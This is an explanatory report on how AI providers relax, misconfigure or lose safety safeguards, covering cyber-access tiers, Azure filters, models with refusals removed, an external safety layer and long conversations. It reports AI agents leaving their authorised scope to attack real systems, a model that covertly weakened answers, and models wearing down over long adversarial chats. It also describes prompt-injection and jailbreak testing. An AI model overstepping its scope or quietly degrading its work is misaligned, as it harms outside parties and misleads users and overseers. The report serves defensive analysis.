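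The effect of a tier also depends on the model. In late November, Blue relaxed safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but customers needed Red to get fewer refusals from Astra. So OpenAI's September figures for Astra with Blue, including the 92% completion rate for exploit requests, no longer applied to Blue customers. A record of "Daybreak Blue" access is therefore incomplete without the model and the date.

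OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Blue as removing the system-level safeguards around Sol but leaving Sol's own refusals in place. For Red, OpenAI trained Sol further to produce GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is better at some specialised attacks and refuses fewer dual-use requests. In OpenAI's comparison on requests for advanced techniques, such as chaining exploits and bypassing logins, Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the system-level safeguards made little difference on these requests because Sol itself would have refused almost all of them.

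In its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI warns that even after a customer is approved, its systems may block, slow or reroute a request that looks high-risk or ambiguous, and the model itself may refuse. This is hard to reconcile with the August statement that Blue "removes those guardrails". OpenAI may have restored some checks since then, or the August wording may have been too broad. Either way, a customer can't tell from the two documents exactly which safeguards are off.

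OpenAI's guides also do not list what the company logs. Joining Daybreak does not by itself change a customer's data-retention settings. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI said it would closely monitor and supervise organisations in Red. The rules are stricter for GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model that OpenAI released to some Red customers on 5 November. Requests must come from an approved network address, and customers whose data OpenAI does not retain must set up a separate arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

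An individual can lose access by switching off the required account security, no longer having a qualifying key, or changing to an ineligible plan. Correcting the problem doesn't automatically restore access. After a lapse in account security, the user must verify their identity again and reapply. Support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

OpenAI has also withdrawn access because of a technical fault in its own verification process. It removed Blue from the affected individual accounts, apologised and asked their owners to reapply. It does not say how many accounts were affected or whether it had approved any of them wrongly. In the OpenAI forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user describes losing access without explanation a day after approval, possibly because of the same fault. A security team could lose access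 during an incident, so it needs a substitute it can switch to.

### What OpenAI tells its customers

Customers may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They must agree to a policy that prohibits cyber abuse and exceeding their permission. They may not resell their access or use it in products for their own customers.

OpenAI has a separate partner programme that lets approved security companies build the models into products and services. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks as participants. A business that buys one of these products could depend on a reduced-safeguard model without having applied for one. OpenAI's Daybreak guides don't explain what the partner must tell that business.

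In the August announcement, OpenAI warned that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment". It advised customers to keep agents away from production systems and the open internet, test the sandbox regularly, specify the permitted systems and actions, and monitor what the agents do. Following this advice would have prevented much of what went wrong in July.

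However, OpenAI mostly recommends these precautions without requiring them. For example, it strongly encouraged Codex users to switch from full-access mode to auto-review. A Blue customer who runs Sol in full-access mode goes without auto-review and at least some of the classifiers, as OpenAI's agents did in July. OpenAI also opened the new tiers before finishing the monitoring improvements it planned for the following weeks.

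The two Daybreak guides explain keys, settings and refusals in detail but do not repeat the warning about misalignment. Neither the guides nor the August announcement requires any training. Organisations have separate onboarding requirements, which may include more. For individuals, OpenAI checks who is signing in but not whether that person knows how to contain an agent.

OpenAI has tried to put more of the protection into the model itself with GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which summarises other outlets' reporting, says that the training included a simulated evaluation modelled on the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI has added monitoring for misalignment. These measures are a better basis for selling the model than vetting alone, but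 a model trained on a simulation of one incident may still leave its scope in a situation that looks different.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model and cost the same. Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic promised to tell the user each time. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5.

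Which safeguards are removed depends on the customer. The first users were members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that protect critical software, and they got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. Its announcement calls this version Mythos 5 in one place and Fable 5 with safeguards removed in another, so the product name alone is not enough to identify which safeguards are off.

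In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older programme that, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, had relaxed safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, which all include Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5, which they also include, running each of ten challenges five times per tier. The challenges require planning and carrying out a cyber operation in several stages. The table combines results from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

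| Access | Who can get it | Runs blocked | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any customer | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense | Security teams, open-source maintainers and some individual researchers | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 (68%) |
| Specialized | A few organisations that test high-risk systems such as power grids | None (safeguards off) | 67.6% |

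The classifiers clearly make Defense more restrictive than Red Team. On this test, they made no measurable difference within Red Team, because Opus 5.5 did as well there as with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions for Red Team customers, including deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems. Otherwise, protection at this tier depends on vetting, monitoring and the model's own training. The test did not measure how often Defense customers are blocked during legitimate work, since all ten challenges were attacks.

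Defense applicants should hear back within a few days, while a Red Team review can take weeks. Red Team applicants get Defense access in the meantime if they qualify. Anthropic reviews Specialized applicants together with the US government. Customers may test only systems they have permission to assess. The reported conditions are verification, security controls and data retention, with no mention of training. Anthropic's June announcement doesn't mention training either, and it doesn't explain how a vetted customer could lose access.

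Anthropic suspended access to both models for a time and later restored it, according to notices on the announcement page. As with OpenAI's verification fault, a customer without another model ready would have had to stop work.

In the June announcement, Anthropic also told customers that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to Opus 4.8. Later tests revealed much worse behaviour, including the supply-chain attack during the AISI evaluation. A security team that relied on the June description would have had little reason to expect the model to leave its scope. Developers therefore need to send such findings to customers who already have access, because they may have set up their sandboxes and monitoring based on the old description.

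### Data that nobody keeps

When Anthropic launched the two models, it required all traffic to be stored for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It promised not to train new models on the data and to log every time a person looked at it. The stored data is meant to help Anthropic find attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier that reads one request at a time can miss.

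By October there was an exception for organisations approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 with zero data retention. Help Net Security reports that they could keep this arrangement in the verification programme for the time being. They would then have fewer blocks and leave no stored record at Anthropic. Live checks might still catch misuse, but Anthropic would have to rely on the customer's logs to reconstruct an incident.

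Anthropic planned to replace the exception with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it expected to introduce in the autumn. Eligible companies would store the data in cloud systems they control, while Anthropic's safeguards against misuse would stay in place. This could resolve a conflict between those safeguards and the needs of security teams, which handle credentials and unpatched flaws that they have good reason not to send to an outside company. The records would be useful in an investigation only if the customer could not delete them early and Anthropic could get access to them quickly.

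### When a weaker model answers

OpenAI's switch to GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's switch to Opus 4.8 are fallbacks built into a product. They are less disruptive than a refusal because a programmer whose harmless request triggers a classifier still gets an answer, usually a good one. Anthropic could therefore set its classifiers cautiously at launch. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

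That average is not very informative about people who do security work all day. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work, so the fallback model could end up doing most of a security team's work.

A fallback model can also introduce a different weakness, as Opus 4.8 did in the test of hidden instructions. Switching models reduces the risk that a user gets dangerous help, but it may increase the risk that an outsider takes control of the user's agent. Operators should test their agents with both the main model and the fallback.

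Users also need to know when the switch happens. In early 2026 OpenAI introduced rerouting before all its programming tools could display a notice.

### The answers that Fable 5 weakened without notice

Fable 5 had one restriction that was "not visible to the user", according to a paragraph in its 319-page system card reported by Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. When Anthropic's safeguards detected work on developing frontier AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, Fable 5 still answered, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness. Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic.

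Criticism began within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" that he could lose access to a leading model in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, described the policy as "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the claim that AI companies use safety to protect their monopolies. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while limiting everyone else.

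Anthropic had defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms of use. Keeping it secret may also make it harder to evade, since users who see a block can reword the request and try again, but may not notice a restriction that only makes the answer mediocre.

The day after the launch, an Anthropic spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." In a message reproduced by Dataconomy, Anthropic promised that from that week flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cyber and biology requests already did. It warned that users might see more false alarms while it adjusted the classifiers. Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison (2026) welcomed the visibility but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals.

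The critics were right about the secrecy. A user who gets a poor answer without a notice can't tell whether the model lacks the ability, the prompt was bad or a safeguard intervened. The user also can't report a false alarm, and may build deliberately weakened code into a working system. An outside researcher measuring how well Fable 5 does AI research would have recorded too low a score, with no refusals to correct for. The small share of affected traffic does not reduce the problem much, because nobody could tell which answers were affected, even though the system card disclosed the general practice.

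The argument for secrecy is weaker still because Anthropic already told users about fallbacks in cybersecurity and biology, where people also have strong motives to get around a block. A notice only has to tell the user that a different model answered or that a safeguard limited the response. It can leave out which words triggered the classifier.

Users also need to know whether a relaxed mode is on. OpenAI warns that an ordinary response from GPT-6.1 Terra does not confirm that Daybreak is on. A customer could therefore believe the relaxed mode is on when it is off or, in an older program, believe it is off when it is on. The simplest remedy is to record, for every request, the model that answered and the tier that applied.

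### Refusals during an emergency

The disagreement over refusals became more urgent after the July breach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Analysis agents using the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which Hugging Face says would usually take days.

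Hugging Face did not yet know who had attacked it, but it noted that the attacker was bound by no usage policy while its own investigators were locked out. It was right about the imbalance, since the attack came from OpenAI's agents, which were running without their production classifiers.

SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, thinks no leading provider offered legitimate incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. Taken literally, her claim overlooks OpenAI's programme, which was already five months old. But a programme that requires an application is of little use to a company that first applies after discovering a break-in. Anthropic now aims to answer Defense applications within a few days, and even that could be longer than an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

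Defenders therefore have to arrange access beforehand. They should also test the model on old attack logs, because some requests may still be refused after approval. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model vetted and ready to run on one's own infrastructure, which also keeps stolen credentials and attack data inside the company. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A company that runs its own model takes over responsibility for the safeguards.

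Explaining what a recorded attack did is different from writing a new one, and developers could reasonably make approval for such explanations much easier to get, particularly for professional incident response companies. Loosening the classifiers for everyone would be a poor solution, because an intruder could also claim to be doing forensic work.

### Who gets access and who does not

Defenders have made good use of relaxed access. Help Net Security reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some partners, who classified their findings in different ways, and it doesn't show how many they would have found with ordinary access. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the programme has not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

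The benefits are uneven, however. Individual researchers cannot apply for the higher tier at either company, even though some do the same work as corporate teams. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Because the US government helps review Specialized applicants, a power company outside the US may depend on that government for access to the tier. Governments can also affect ordinary releases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the model first went to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request.

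Some researchers also object to the limits on people who are granted access. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report that these researchers consider Blue too restrictive, because attackers can download models with the safeguards removed. The objection is serious where those models are good enough for the attack. It is weaker where the restricted model is much more capable, because giving more people access would also give an impostor capabilities they could not get elsewhere.

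Wider access also gives unauthorised people more ways to get in. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview had never passed the vetting for a security programme. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals use Daybreak, and each account is a possible target for theft. The physical keys protect well against account theft, but they cannot stop an approved employee from misusing the model.

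Both companies offer help with the cost. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Credits do not help those who are ineligible for access.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner service, launched in October, avoids part of the problem by giving open-source projects free, regular security scans by the company's strongest models. The maintainers get the results without needing relaxed access to a model. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) describes Mythos 5 scans for companies, with mandatory human review. A scanning service can't replace a model during an emergency, and its customers depend on Anthropic to run the scans safely. But it can find flaws in code for people who would never pass the vetting, and far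 fewer of them need an account that could be stolen.

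## Safeguards the customer controls in cloud services and downloadable models

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which safeguards to relax for each vetted customer. Customers of a cloud service can adjust some filters themselves, and anyone who downloads a model can change everything about it, including its safety training. In both cases, the resulting system may behave differently from the one the developer tested.

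### What Azure customers can change

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that check both the user's prompt and the model's answer for four kinds of harmful content (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and rate its severity as safe, low, medium or high. By default, Microsoft blocks anything rated medium or high. Other filters check for jailbreaks and copies of published text and code.

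None of the four categories covers cyberattacks, so a request for a working exploit could pass these filters even at their strictest setting. Microsoft's terms of use prohibit customers from using its AI services to support unlawful attacks, but the terms alone don't block anything.

Any customer can make the four filters stricter, so that they also block low-severity content, or looser, so that they block only high-severity content. Customers need approval to use the settings Microsoft calls "No filters" and "Annotate only". With "Annotate only", the classifiers still label harmful content but let it through, much like the observation-only mode in OpenAI's tests. "Annotate only" is normally the better choice for a customer who needs unblocked answers.

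Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. A small company may therefore be unable to apply, even if it has a good reason to.

Switching off the filters leaves the model's safety training in place. In a support-forum exchange (Yoshioka and Jha, 2025), a customer who had disabled the filters still got refusals, and a moderator thought the refusals probably came from the model itself.

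Microsoft also monitors Azure for signs of abuse and can suspend a customer's access. Some customers handle confidential data and don't want Microsoft's staff to read it, so Microsoft lets eligible customers apply to have this monitoring modified too. A customer with both approvals could be running without filters or human review, and a record of the filter settings alone would not show that human review was off.

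### What the customer takes on

Microsoft requires all customers to control their applications' inputs and outputs, test the applications continuously, provide human oversight and give users a way to report abuse. If an application acts on its own, people must be able to monitor it and intervene, and the customer must have controls that warn of failures. The rules on prohibited content apply whatever the filter settings. Microsoft's classifiers help meet these requirements when the filters are on, and a customer who switches the filters off has to replace that help with other measures.

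The customer may also lose some legal protection. Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright and other intellectual property claims over the models' output. According to Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, a customer whose application generates open-ended text is covered only if the jailbreak filter and the published-text filter are both set to block. The customer must also keep a report of its own tests and, if it asks Microsoft to defend it, show that it met the requirements. This probably gives customers a stronger reason to keep good records than a general duty to use AI responsibly, because a customer without evidence could have to pay for its own defence.

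### Settings that are easy to misread

Microsoft's overview of guardrails, its newer name for these filters, labels the "Low" threshold "least restrictive" and the "High" threshold "most restrictive", but the descriptions beside the labels show the opposite. "Low" flags everything from low severity upwards, while "High" flags only the most severe content. A customer who relied on the labels to choose the strictest filter would get the loosest one. A deployment record should therefore state what the filter blocks, for example "blocks medium and high", rather than just the name of the setting.

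If a customer assigns a guardrail to an agent, it completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail checks for violence in the user's messages and the final answer, but not in the commands the agent sends to its tools or in what the tools return. The customer has to add those checks separately. Without them, an agent could take a harmful action and then report it in a harmless sentence that passes the filter.

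A program can also override the deployment's guardrail for a single request by adding a line to that request. The deployment's settings therefore don't prove which guardrail applied to a particular answer, so the application should log the guardrail's name with each request. One practical reason to be selective about checks, according to Microsoft, is that each point at which a guardrail scans content adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds.

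### When the filter does not run

If Azure's filter is down or takes too long, Microsoft still completes the request without filtering and adds an error marker to the response.

Suppose a tutoring company runs a chatbot for school pupils on Azure, and the content filter times out while checking an answer. The response still contains the full text and has status code 200, which means the request succeeded. Its stated reason for ending is "stop", as for an ordinary answer. The only warning is in the `content_filter_results` field, which contains an error with the code `content_filter_error` and a message that the contents are not filtered. If the chatbot displays every successful response, the pupil will see unfiltered text and nobody at the company will notice.

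Microsoft advises developers to check for this error, but they could easily miss the advice. The sample code in Microsoft's separate guide to configuring the filters handles a blocked request and otherwise prints the answer, without checking whether the filter ran. An older Microsoft page gives the field's name as `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". A program that looked for the wrong name would find no error and treat the answer as checked.

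It is safer to look for evidence that the filter ran. When annotations are on, a response that the filter has checked includes a severity rating for each of the four categories. The chatbot could withhold any answer missing any of the four ratings, and apply the same check to the prompt. This would catch a missing or renamed field as well as the documented error.

The company then has to decide what to do with the withheld answer. The chatbot could first retry the filter, since a timeout may be brief. If the filter fails again, the chatbot could send the text to a second filter or tell the pupil that the service is temporarily unavailable. It should log every failure and alert staff when several occur close together, because that suggests an outage.

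If the filter fails, it makes sense for a school tutor to stop responding (fail closed), since a short interruption does little harm. A hospital tool that summarises notes for doctors might reasonably continue without the filter, because its users are professionals, they may need the summary quickly, and medical notes often mention injuries and self-harm anyway. Its log should still record which summaries were unfiltered.

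An agent should usually stop sooner than a chatbot, which can hold back an unchecked answer. If a check fails, the agent should pause before its next action, because it can't take back an email once it has sent it.

Many chatbots also display an answer while the model is still writing it. By the time the program detects that the filter failed, the pupil may already have read part of the answer. Microsoft's example of a filter failure covers only answers delivered in one piece. A company that wants to fail closed may have to hold back each part until the filter has rated it, or stop displaying answers live. An optional mode that filters text after delivering it creates a similar problem, and Microsoft's copyright protection does not cover text that this mode flags too late.

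Microsoft doesn't publish how often the filter fails. If a service produced a million answers a day and the filter failed on one in ten thousand, users would get 100 unfiltered answers daily. Most would be harmless, because most requests are harmless and the model can still refuse harmful ones. But failures might not be random, because someone who found a way to slow down the filter could get unfiltered answers on purpose.

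Microsoft suggests confirming that the filter is active by sending a test prompt that it should block. This doesn't test what the application does when the filter is down. Developers can test that by giving the application a copy of the error response and checking that it withholds the text.

Failing open lets Microsoft keep many customers' services running during an outage, but customers who have never read about the error marker accept the risk without knowing it. A visible setting that let each customer choose between failing open and failing closed would be better than relying on every developer to find the marker.

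### Downloadable models without refusals

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models from which people had removed refusals with one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The count excludes models altered by other methods, but it probably includes many versions of the same original models.

Free software has made the alteration much easier. The creator of one such tool claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 models and have downloaded those models 13 million times. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, since one person or program can download it repeatedly.

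*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, describes tests that the Financial Times ran with Alice, an AI security company. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded indoor space, produced code for stealing credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. An altered version of Meta's Llama 3.3 answered a question about the lethal dose of a poison, which the original model had refused to answer.

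These tests show that the models comply, but not how much they would help an attacker. The report doesn't describe anyone checking whether the answers were correct or comparing them with what a search engine would find. This limitation doesn't apply to the stories of abuse, because the text itself is the harm.

Evidence of real misuse is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and that a cybercrime forum user recommended a refusal-removal tool to someone who wanted to make scam calls. Since these models run on the user's own computer and don't need the internet, researchers can't easily tell how typical such cases are.

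### What is lost besides refusals

The developer of a downloaded model can't apply its own filters, monitor how the model is used, or withdraw it the way OpenAI withdrew its long-running model. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the old copies or make people update them. Google told the Financial Times that it tests its open models carefully before launch, and a person close to Meta said that Meta doesn't release versions that pose a "catastrophic" risk without sufficient safeguards. These checks matter more for a downloadable model than for a hosted one, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

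A model whose refusals have been removed may also encourage harmful plans, as well as provide information. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, told WXXI News that some altered models cheerfully encourage a user who proposes to build a bomb, and he worries about the effect on isolated people. This is one researcher's observation, not a measurement.

A business that downloads such a model to avoid needless refusals may be unable to restore useful refusals through the system prompt, as the study of helpful-only models from the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programmes suggests.

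Someone who publishes an altered model could make it safer to use by adding details that a label such as "uncensored" leaves out: the exact original model, the behaviour they tried to remove, and whether they repeated the original's tests afterwards. For a business, the most useful test would check whether the model still follows a system prompt that limits what it may do.

Models without refusals have legitimate uses. WXXI News mentions cybersecurity research, catching criminals and simulating terrorist attacks for the police. Some of this work may not need an altered model, though, since Hugging Face analysed the July attack with GLM-5.2, an ordinary downloadable model.

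Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created the tool used to make the 3,500 models, objects to a few companies deciding what everyone's AI may discuss. He also argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. His first objection is reasonable when models refuse harmless or controversial questions, but much less persuasive when they refuse to help with weapons, because the person at risk didn't choose the model.

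Restricting distribution has limits. Hugging Face can restrict access to models made for harmful purposes, but Weidmann is preparing ways to keep his tool available if platforms remove the altered models. The Irish Times reports that GitHub prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because the code has educational value.

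Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for its GPT-OSS models. Early research suggests this can reduce how often a model gives harmful information about biological weapons. Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never acquired, so this safeguard should survive that removal better than safety training does. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago warns that such a model might be "naive" and fail to recognise malicious use. That would be a drawback in an ordinary model, but a model without refusals would presumably help even if it recognised the malicious use.

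The most capable models cannot be downloaded, which limits the harm for now. The International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the British government, estimates that downloadable models are less than a year behind. If that gap holds, vetting customers before they can use a new capability gives defenders less than a year before a comparable model without refusals becomes freely available.

### Can a customer put safeguards back?

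A company that runs a downloaded model can add its own filter. Microsoft's *AI Guardrails Implementation in a Disconnected Environment*, a design document for sites without internet access, recommends a small classifier called Llama-Guard-3-1B. In Microsoft's evaluation, this classifier wrongly flagged 0.61% of harmless content and missed 19% of harmful content. A larger version missed 38%. The document doesn't show whether Microsoft approved the design.

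A filter that misses 19% of harmful answers can be useful behind a model that seldom gives one. It is much less useful behind a model that always complies, because 19% of harmful requests would then get a harmful answer past the filter. Adding a filter therefore doesn't fully compensate for removing the model's refusals.

Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues at Intel (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, built and tested a different kind of external safeguard, a layer of software that works around a model without changing it. First, fixed rules search each request for suspicious words and phrases and give it a risk score. The layer then adds safety instructions to the system prompt, with extra guidance if the request triggered a rule. It also uses a technique called spotlighting, which puts outside documents between markers and tells the model to treat them as data, not as instructions. Finally, if the risk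 score is high and the answer looks like a set of working instructions, the layer replaces the answer with a refusal.

In the November 2026 version of their preprint, the researchers ran six models with and without the layer on 300 test items, 225 of which were attacks. The attacks included harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmful tasks for agents and documents with hidden instructions. Other AI models judged the answers.

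| Model | Unsafe answers without the layer | Unsafe answers with the layer | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9% | 7.1% | 0.035 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2% | 3.6% | 0.036 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 4.4% | 0.238 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.210 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0% | 4.9% | 0.648 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the layer had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the layer significantly improved the two weakest models and made no significant difference to the other four.

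This result is tentative. Khan and colleagues ran each model only once per condition, and they note that the two significant results came from 18 tests with no correction for multiple comparisons. About one of the 18 would be expected to reach significance by chance.

The p-values also don't fit the percentages beside them. The researchers report a p-value of 0.238 for Claude Haiku 5.5, which went from 12 unsafe answers to 10, but their test can't give a p-value below 0.5 for a change that small. In an earlier comparison they appear to have counted needless refusals of harmless requests together with unsafe answers, and they probably did the same here. If only unsafe answers were counted, Gemma's improvement would still be significant, and Claude Haiku 4.5's drop from nine to two might be as well. The paper is therefore weak evidence that the layer does nothing for stronger models, and clearer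 evidence that those models had few unsafe answers left to prevent.

### Which parts of the layer worked

Spotlighting was the most reliable part. Used alone, it stopped all six models from following instructions hidden in documents. It also adds little overhead, since it only puts a few words around each document.

The rules contributed much less. They flagged 38.7% of the attacks, and the models handled flagged attacks no more safely than unflagged ones. Simple spelling changes reduced the share flagged to 0.4%. The researchers conclude that the benefit came from the added instructions and the spotlighting.

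One of the layer's instructions made some attacks more successful. When the rules found nothing suspicious, the layer added a message that it had detected no sign of harm and that the model should complete the task. A disguised harmful request could therefore reach the model with this message attached. On disguised harmful agent tasks, Haiku 5.5's completion rate rose from 0% without the layer to 16% with a slightly later version of it, and MAI Code's rose from 12% to 28%. Each increase amounts to only four of the 25 tasks. Rewording the instruction brought the rates down to 0% and 8%, but rewording or removing it also made the models refuse more harmless tasks.

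The layer's effect also varied by model. Its first version, which the researchers had tuned on Claude Haiku 4.5, raised the success rate of harmful requests to GPT-5.3-Codex from 1.3% to 10.7%. The test was small and the increase was not statistically significant, but it is a good reason to repeat the tests whenever a company changes the model behind its safeguards.

### What this means for models without refusals

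The test doesn't directly show whether a customer can replace refusals that have been removed, because the researchers don't describe any of the six models as having lost its refusals this way. Even the weakest model answered safely in about 87% of attacks.

Much of the layer's benefit came from instructions, which a model without refusals may ignore, so the layer may not help such a model most, even though it has far more room for improvement. The check on answers doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but it acts only when the rules give the request a high risk score, and the rules miss most attacks. Spotlighting might still work, since it requires the model to ignore a stranger's instructions rather than to refuse its user, but someone would have to test this.

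Khan and colleagues recommend testing the model alone first, always using spotlighting, and adding the other safeguards only where the model's results leave room for improvement. Most businesses would find it simpler to start with a model that still has its refusals and adjust the system prompt if it refuses too much. A business that needs an altered model should check its answers with a separate classifier and block them when the classifier is unavailable.

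A filter added to a downloaded model can protect the public from a company's chatbot, or the company from its own employees, but it doesn't protect anyone from the person who controls the computer, because that person can easily switch the filter off.

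## Safeguards that weaken without anyone deciding it

Operators can lose protection without noticing when a conversation grows long, someone modifies the model to make it cheaper to run, or an update alters its instructions. A list of settings would still show every safeguard as on, whereas a person who switches off a filter or removes a model's refusals knows that the protection is gone.

### Long conversations

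In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. In an example from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the chatbot might suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but much later in the same conversation give an answer that its safeguards are meant to prevent.

*After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (Edwards, 2025) reports that OpenAI published its post shortly after The New York Times covered a lawsuit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked with ChatGPT at length before his death by suicide in April 2025. The post mentions "recent heartbreaking cases" but doesn't name any, and it doesn't say whether OpenAI's safeguards had weakened in Raine's conversations.

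OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. The model stays the same during a chat, but the text it reads before each answer changes, because that text includes the user's earlier messages and the model's own replies. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. The safety training and the classifiers could therefore both fail in the same conversation.

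At the time, ChatGPT already suggested a break during very long sessions. After a later update to GPT-5, OpenAI reported that the model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further changes from May 2026. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to interpret requests in light of earlier warning signs and added safety summaries, short notes that record such signs for use in later conversations. The system keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

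OpenAI says the May changes improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gives no absolute rates, but a rate above two thirds can't rise by 50%, so before the update ChatGPT gave the intended response in at most about 67% of the long suicide and self-harm tests. This shows how much the earlier 95% depended on the choice of test. OpenAI designed the long tests to be difficult, so the 67% doesn't describe ordinary use.

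The summaries also need checking. OpenAI's evaluations rated them 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In the AISI incident, an agent kept attacking a real person's project partly because a summary contained a wrong guess. An error in a safety summary could similarly affect every later answer that relies on it.

### Length, pressure and context

Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured how the safety of models' replies declines over long conversations in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They had three downloadable models each talk to a second copy of itself, which played a user who kept pursuing one harmful request, about either specialised medical advice or weapons. A classifier labelled 85 to 100% of first replies safe, depending on the model and request. The share fell to 38 to 61% by the sixth reply and 15 to 44% by the fifty-first.

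Some decline would occur even if the model were equally likely to refuse at every turn. If it had a 2% chance of giving in at each reply and kept helping once it had given in, it would be helping in about 64% of conversations after 51 replies. Salmani and Lewis don't attribute the decline to length alone. They found that replies kept getting less safe while the classifier rated the simulated user's messages as increasingly harmless, which suggests that the earlier conversation affects the replies as well as the latest message. Their evidence comes from two requests and a single classifier, which may have missed harmful requests that were mildly worded.

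*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of context. The researchers took real chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and asked newer models to write the next reply. They never fed the new replies back into the conversation, so a model's replies couldn't worsen the context for its later ones. When they added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

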